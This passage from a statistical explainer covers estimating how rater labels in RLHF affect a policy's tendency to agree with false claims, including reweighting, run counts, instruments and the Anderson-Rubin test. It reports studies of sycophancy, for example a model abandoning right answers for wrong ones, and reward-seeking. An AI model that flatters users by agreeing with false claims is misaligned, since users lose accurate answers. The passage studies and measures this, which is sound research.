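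The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal. The team's formula caps each weight at 10 and then raises it to the power of 0.001, so no comparison could count more than 0.23 per cent above normal. A pair that the current policy was 10⁴⁰ times less likely to write would lose only about 9 per cent of its weight. Such weights can't reproduce the data that the current policy would have generated. Exact weights did work in a toy task where each response was a pair of numbers. The policy came close to the best possible result, while ordinary training stalled.

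Ackermann and colleagues' theory helps explain why they flattened the weights. They prove that a reward model trained with exact weights approaches the best fit for the current policy as the data grow, but their upper bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 145, the same guarantee requires about 21,000 times as many comparisons as when it is 1. Like Rege's proof, theirs assumes that the prompts and the judges' preferences don't depend on the policy. That was true in the experiment because the judge was a fixed program.

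The method also needs the sampling probability of every response, which a developer may not have for responses from other companies' models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses without importance weights. This can improve training, but it doesn't estimate what comparisons an altered policy would have produced.

### What still needs randomisation

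Reweighting deals with one cause of feedback, which is that the policy decides what raters compare. It can't show what other raters would have chosen, because a rater's choice doesn't come with a known probability. To learn the effect of hiring raters who like agreement, a developer needs labels from those raters, and random assignment is still the best way to compare them with the existing raters' labels.

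A fixed rule that removes pairs with very different lengths treats the same pair identically under either policy, so the remaining comparisons can still be reweighted. But if staff tighten the rule after noticing that a policy has become long-winded, their decision gives the policy an effect on which comparisons remain that the weights don't account for.

| What would differ | Can reweighting handle it? | Alternative |
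|---|---|---|
| Responses to the same prompts | Yes, if the policies are similar and sampling had no cut-offs | Collect new comparisons from the altered policy |
| Raters or their instructions | No | Assign raters or instructions at random |
| Prompts or users that the policy attracts | No | Use a fixed prompt list, or assign users to policies at random |
| Guidelines or filters that staff change in response to the policy | No | Set the rules in advance, or randomise the changes |

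A developer who suspects that the policy affects its data in ways the log doesn't record can estimate b by two methods and compare the results. Reweighting measures only the feedback that passes through recorded responses. Randomly assigning separate groups of users to two policies, and collecting comparisons from each group, also captures changes in what those users ask and how they judge. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, and the weights aren't so extreme that the reweighted estimate is unreliable, the policy probably does have unrecorded effects on its data.

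## How many training runs would an estimate need, and how would a false assumption show?

A developer who trains one policy on each of two sets of labels has only two observations, even if each set contains a million comparisons. All the comparisons in a run produce one policy with one agreement rate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, because the random starting values and the order of the examples affect the result. Even two runs on identical data would differ, so the developer can't attribute the difference between the two policies to the labels.

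Testing each policy on more prompts doesn't solve this, because a model's results on all the test questions share the randomness of the run that produced it (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*). In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with the same objective gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Each estimate was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

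### How many runs are enough

Suppose a coin splits the runs into two arms of n runs each. Let σ be the standard deviation of the agreement rate between runs on the same data, and Δ the difference the developer hopes to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

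The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. If σ is 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 6 runs per arm and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 141. (With so few runs, having to estimate σ from the same data raises the 6 to 7.)

Measuring an effect precisely takes more runs than detecting it. In the earlier two-group example, the label sets differed by 10 points of lean and the policies by 5 points of agreement, which gave an estimate of 0.5. With 6 runs per arm and a σ of 3 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 0.16 to 0.84. Narrowing it to 0.4 to 0.6 would take about 70 runs per arm.

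The developer can reuse the same two label sets for every run, which saves rating costs but limits the conclusion to those two sets. To draw conclusions about agreement-leaning raters in general, the developer would need labels from several separately recruited groups of each kind.

### How much do repeated runs vary?

The most relevant evidence comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers to opinion surveys, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Of the models' answers that matched one party's majority view, they measured the share that matched the Democrats'. The typical standard deviation of this share was 1.2 to 2.3 points with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and 1.8 to 7.6 points with training sequences that included reinforcement learning. To detect a 5-point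 difference, a developer would need 4 runs per arm if the standard deviation were 2.3 points, but 37 if it were 7.6.

The spread differs between experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of example instructions and answers, scored from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness across five seeds.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports five repeats of one fine-tuning set-up, each with a different random sample of data. The results still varied by much less than the effects under study, which were typically 30 to 60 points.

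Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) had a less reassuring result in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, when they fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three seeds gave accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This 7.7-point range was larger than the differences between datasets and training methods that they had been interpreting. But the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed between seeds, so σ depends on which behaviour the developer measures.

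Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate it at 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent probability would take about 11 runs per arm. With σ at the low and high ends of the 95 per cent interval, the same formula gives 3 and about 406 runs per arm. A developer can get a better estimate of σ by running two seeds on each of many datasets and averaging the variances, as Vary and colleagues do. They found that for GPT-2 the variance from retraining noise was 0.39 times the variance from training on different random subsets of the data, while for a small image classifier it was 3.4 times.

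### Pairing runs to reduce noise

The developer can also train policies in pairs that share a seed but use different labels. If the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 71 pairs, which is half as many runs as before. A higher correlation would reduce the number further.

Both policies in a pair should share their starting values and the order of their examples. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly and found that its loss varied almost as much when only one of these changed as when both did. Order can matter a great deal in small datasets. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on ten subsets of translation data, each in ten orders. With 100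 examples per subset, order accounted for 53 to 90 per cent of the variance in scores. With ten orders per subset, we would expect about 90 per cent if the choice of examples made no difference.

It is uncertain how many runs pairing would save here. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured the gain from DPO within each of five seeds, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and found an average gain of 0.089 with a standard deviation of only 0.010. But this compares each model before and after DPO, whereas two policies trained on different labels may diverge even if they share a seed. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the effect of data on one model, with all the randomness fixed, from the average effect over retrainings. One pair estimates the effect on one model, but the developer needs several pairs to estimate the average effect.

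### Can one run contain the whole experiment?

Training dozens of policies is expensive, so a developer might prefer to randomise topics within a single run. The developer would flip a coin for each topic to decide whether it gets agreement-leaning labels, then compare the finished policy's agreement rates on the two sets of topics. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) discusses such designs, which suit questions like whether training on a document makes a model memorise it, because each document has its own outcome and one run can contain thousands.

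The comparison assumes that labels on one topic don't affect behaviour on another, which is doubtful because all topics share the policy's parameters. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) treats every item in a jointly trained model as potentially interfering with every other. To handle this, it assumes that no single item changes the model much. That may be reasonable for one document, but the topic experiment changes the labels for half the topics.

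Experiments provide direct evidence of spillovers between topics. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on survey answers about a single topic moved its answers on other topics closer to people's in all but one of the combinations tested. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues on political opinions, training also shifted answers to questions it hadn't covered, though by less.

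Suppose there are two topics, medicine and politics, and only medicine gets labels that lean toward agreement. Each extra point of lean in the medical comparisons raises the agreement rate by 0.5 points on medicine and 0.3 points on politics, a difference of 0.2. If the effects add up, shifting both topics would raise agreement by 0.8 points on each, so the difference between topics is only a quarter of the effect of changing the whole dataset. If the spillover onto politics were 0.5, the difference would be zero. Adding topics doesn't remove the error, because the spillover also reaches the added comparison topics.

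The developer can measure the spillover by varying the share of topics with agreement-leaning labels across runs. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) reviews methods for when interference stays within separate groups, and separate training runs should satisfy that condition. But this again requires many runs.

Another option is to flip a coin in each round of one long project, which gives one observation per round. Fifteen rounds, as in Meta's chatbot project, would be just enough to detect a 5-point effect if the agreement rate varied by only 3 points for other reasons. Three points seems optimistic when prompts and fine-tuning examples also change.

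### When the instrument barely moves the data

In the two-group design, the developer knows the lean of both label sets, so only the effect on behaviour is uncertain. In a running loop, the lean also varies for other reasons, and the developer has to estimate how far the instrument moved it. That shift is the denominator of the instrumental estimate. If the shift is close to zero, economists call the instrument weak, and a small error in estimating it can greatly change the result or reverse its sign.

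The standard check of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic. For one instrument, it is the estimated shift divided by its standard error, then squared, so a 10-point shift with a standard error of 2 gives an F of 25. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) traces the popular cutoff of 10 to a 1997 result by Staiger and Stock. If the expected F exceeds 10, the bias is at most a tenth of plain regression's, and the usual 95 per cent intervals contain the truth at least 85 per cent of the time. *Weak-instrument-robust subvector inference in instrumental variables regression* (2024) cites later work showing that tests can still be badly misleading at that cutoff.

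Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, are less worried about cases with a single instrument, because a weak instrument also produces a large standard error, which usually makes the interval wide enough to include the true effect. They show that a nominal 5 per cent test rejects the true value less than 10 per cent of the time, however weak the instrument, if the correlation between the unexplained parts of the cause and the outcome is below 0.76. That correlation was at most 0.47 in the three well-known economic studies they examine. They also advise against discarding results with a low F, because this selects the samples in which the first stage happened to look strong.

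Their reassuring result may not hold for every RLHF loop. In the earlier simultaneous example, with b at 0.8, the correlation is 0.62 if u and v have equal variance and 0.85 if u has four times the variance of v. The result also assumes that the estimates are approximately normal, which is questionable with only a few rounds.

The Anderson-Rubin test is safer because it avoids dividing by the shift. The analyst picks a possible value of a, subtracts a times d from each round's y, and checks whether the remainder differs between the two results of the coin. If the value is correct and the instrument is valid, only u remains, and it should not differ between the two results. The confidence interval contains every value of a that the test does not reject.

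The table shows three invented cases in which the agreement rate rises by half as much as the lean. The standard error of the shift in lean is 2 points, and other causes of behaviour add an independent standard error of 1.5 points.

| Shift in lean | F | Usual 95% interval for *a* | Anderson-Rubin interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 5 points | 6.25 | −0.09 to 1.09 | −0.45 to 1.45 |
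| 3 points | 2.25 | −0.48 to 1.48 | Any value |

With one instrument, the Anderson-Rubin interval is unbounded whenever F is below about 4. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) argues that unbounded intervals are informative because they show that the data can't support a conclusion.

### Why not simply retrain and compare?

A developer who can assign labels at random could train policies on each set of labels and compare them. This is often the best option, and it is enough for deciding whether to adopt a particular set of instructions. An instrument adds no evidence that an effect exists, since the Anderson-Rubin test of a = 0 is the same comparison between the two arms.

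An instrument helps when assignment changes the data less than intended. Suppose new instructions should raise the lean by 10 points, but many raters ignore them and it rises by only 4. The resulting policies agree with false claims 2 points more often. That difference is a valid estimate of the effect of issuing those instructions to those raters. Dividing 2 by 4 gives an effect of 0.5 points per point of lean, which predicts a 5-point rise in agreement if the next vendor enforces the instructions fully. The prediction requires the exclusion restriction and a roughly constant effect over that range.

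With an effect per point, the developer can also compare experiments that moved the lean by different amounts, or combine a with the feedback coefficient to forecast drift. If the developer can set the lean exactly, for example by flipping labels, they could measure the curve directly by retraining the policy at several levels.

Randomised retraining is also the benchmark for methods that need less compute. Vary and colleagues describe how researchers test data-attribution methods, such as influence functions, by retraining on random subsets of the data and comparing the results with the methods' predictions. A developer who relies on an accidental instrument in old records could similarly check the result on a small model with randomly assigned labels.

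### Outcomes that came before the instrument

The developer can first check whether the instrument appears to affect something that happened before it was assigned. This means comparing the previous policy's agreement rate in rounds where the coin came up heads with its rate in rounds where it came up tails. A difference beyond chance suggests that people interfered with the assignment, or that the instrument persisted from earlier rounds.

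Developers can often make this comparison with saved checkpoints. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The rate at which the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one was 53.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 48.0 per cent after the preference training that followed, and 42.6 per cent in the final model. Two projects' released models could therefore differ in sycophancy because of training done before any preference data was used.

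This check cannot detect problems that arise after assignment, such as raters who also start to favour short answers. It is also useless when every run starts from the same checkpoint, because the runs have no earlier differences to find. It needs as many runs as any other comparison, so with six runs per arm it could easily miss a 3-point imbalance.

### Behaviours the labels should not affect

Next, the developer can test behaviours that a change in agreeableness should not affect, such as accuracy in arithmetic or the length of answers to neutral questions. If the agreement-leaning labels shorten those answers, the instrument has probably changed more than d.

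Training on one behaviour can affect another, so a change in an unrelated behaviour doesn't prove a violation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that seemingly neutral preference data could make models of 7 to 8 billion parameters more sycophantic, depending on which models had written the responses. Liu and colleagues trained small models on teacher models' answers to maths, commonsense and general-knowledge questions. The small models picked up some of their teachers' political, educational and religious leanings, and those whose teachers had opposite leanings ended up 1 to 6 points apart on average. If opinions can spread through maths answers, agreeableness could plausibly affect answer length without any separate preference for brevity.

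Passing this check doesn't establish the exclusion restriction, because a direct path might affect only how the policy responds to false claims. For example, a preference for brevity could make those responses too short to include a correction, but leave answers to neutral questions unchanged because they are already short.

### Whether different instruments agree

A developer with two instruments, such as rater groups and targeted label flips, can estimate *a* with each. If both instruments are valid and the effect is constant, the estimates should differ only by chance. Londschien describes a formal version of this comparison, the J test, which dates from work by Sargan in 1958 and Hansen in 1982.

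The test has little power with few runs. If each instrument has 6 runs per arm and moves the lean by 10 points, and σ is 3 points, the two estimates must differ by about 0.48 to be statistically distinguishable, so estimates of 0.5 and 0.1 would pass. The test also cannot detect a bias that both instruments share, for example if both sets of labels reward brevity to the same degree.

Valid instruments can disagree. Label flips and rater groups may change different parts of the data, so each could correctly estimate a different local effect. Disagreement can also make a result look more precise than it is. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024) explains that, with several instruments, the Anderson-Rubin test also checks whether they agree. When they are almost incompatible, few values of *a* pass the test, and the interval may be narrow only because the instruments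 disagree.

### Allowing for a small direct path

No check can prove that the instrument's direct effect is exactly zero, so the last step is to calculate how much a small one would matter. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (Lee, 2026) develops a method in which the researcher sets a limit, g, on that effect.

 With one instrument and no sampling error, a then lies between

$$\frac{\Delta y - g}{\Delta d} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Delta y + g}{\Delta d}$$

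where Δy and Δd are the instrument's effects on behaviour and on the data lean, and Δd is positive.

In the two-group example, Δy is 5 points and Δd is 10. If the raters' taste for brevity could change the agreement rate by up to 2 points in either direction, a is between 0.3 and 0.7. This direct path would have to reach 5 points to explain the whole effect. With 6 runs per arm and σ at 3 points, sampling error widens the range to about −0.04 to 1.04, so the developer could not rule out zero.

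Earlier methods of this kind often relied on the usual standard errors, which can mislead when the instrument is weak. Lee instead keeps every value of *a* that passes the Anderson-Rubin test for at least one permitted direct effect. The two approaches gave nearly identical ranges in a study of retirement saving with a strong instrument, but Lee's ranges were substantially wider in a study of schooling and earnings with much weaker instruments.

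The calculation can't show whether the limit g is large enough. With one instrument, the data are always compatible with a direct effect of zero, because some value of *a* will fit. Two instruments can show that g is too small. If each moves the lean by 10 points but one raises agreement by 5 points and the other by 3, at least one must have a direct effect of 1 point or more for the same *a* to fit both. But the data don't show which one. The developer has to justify g with other evidence, such as a separate experiment that changes the raters' preference for brevity and measures its effect on agreement.
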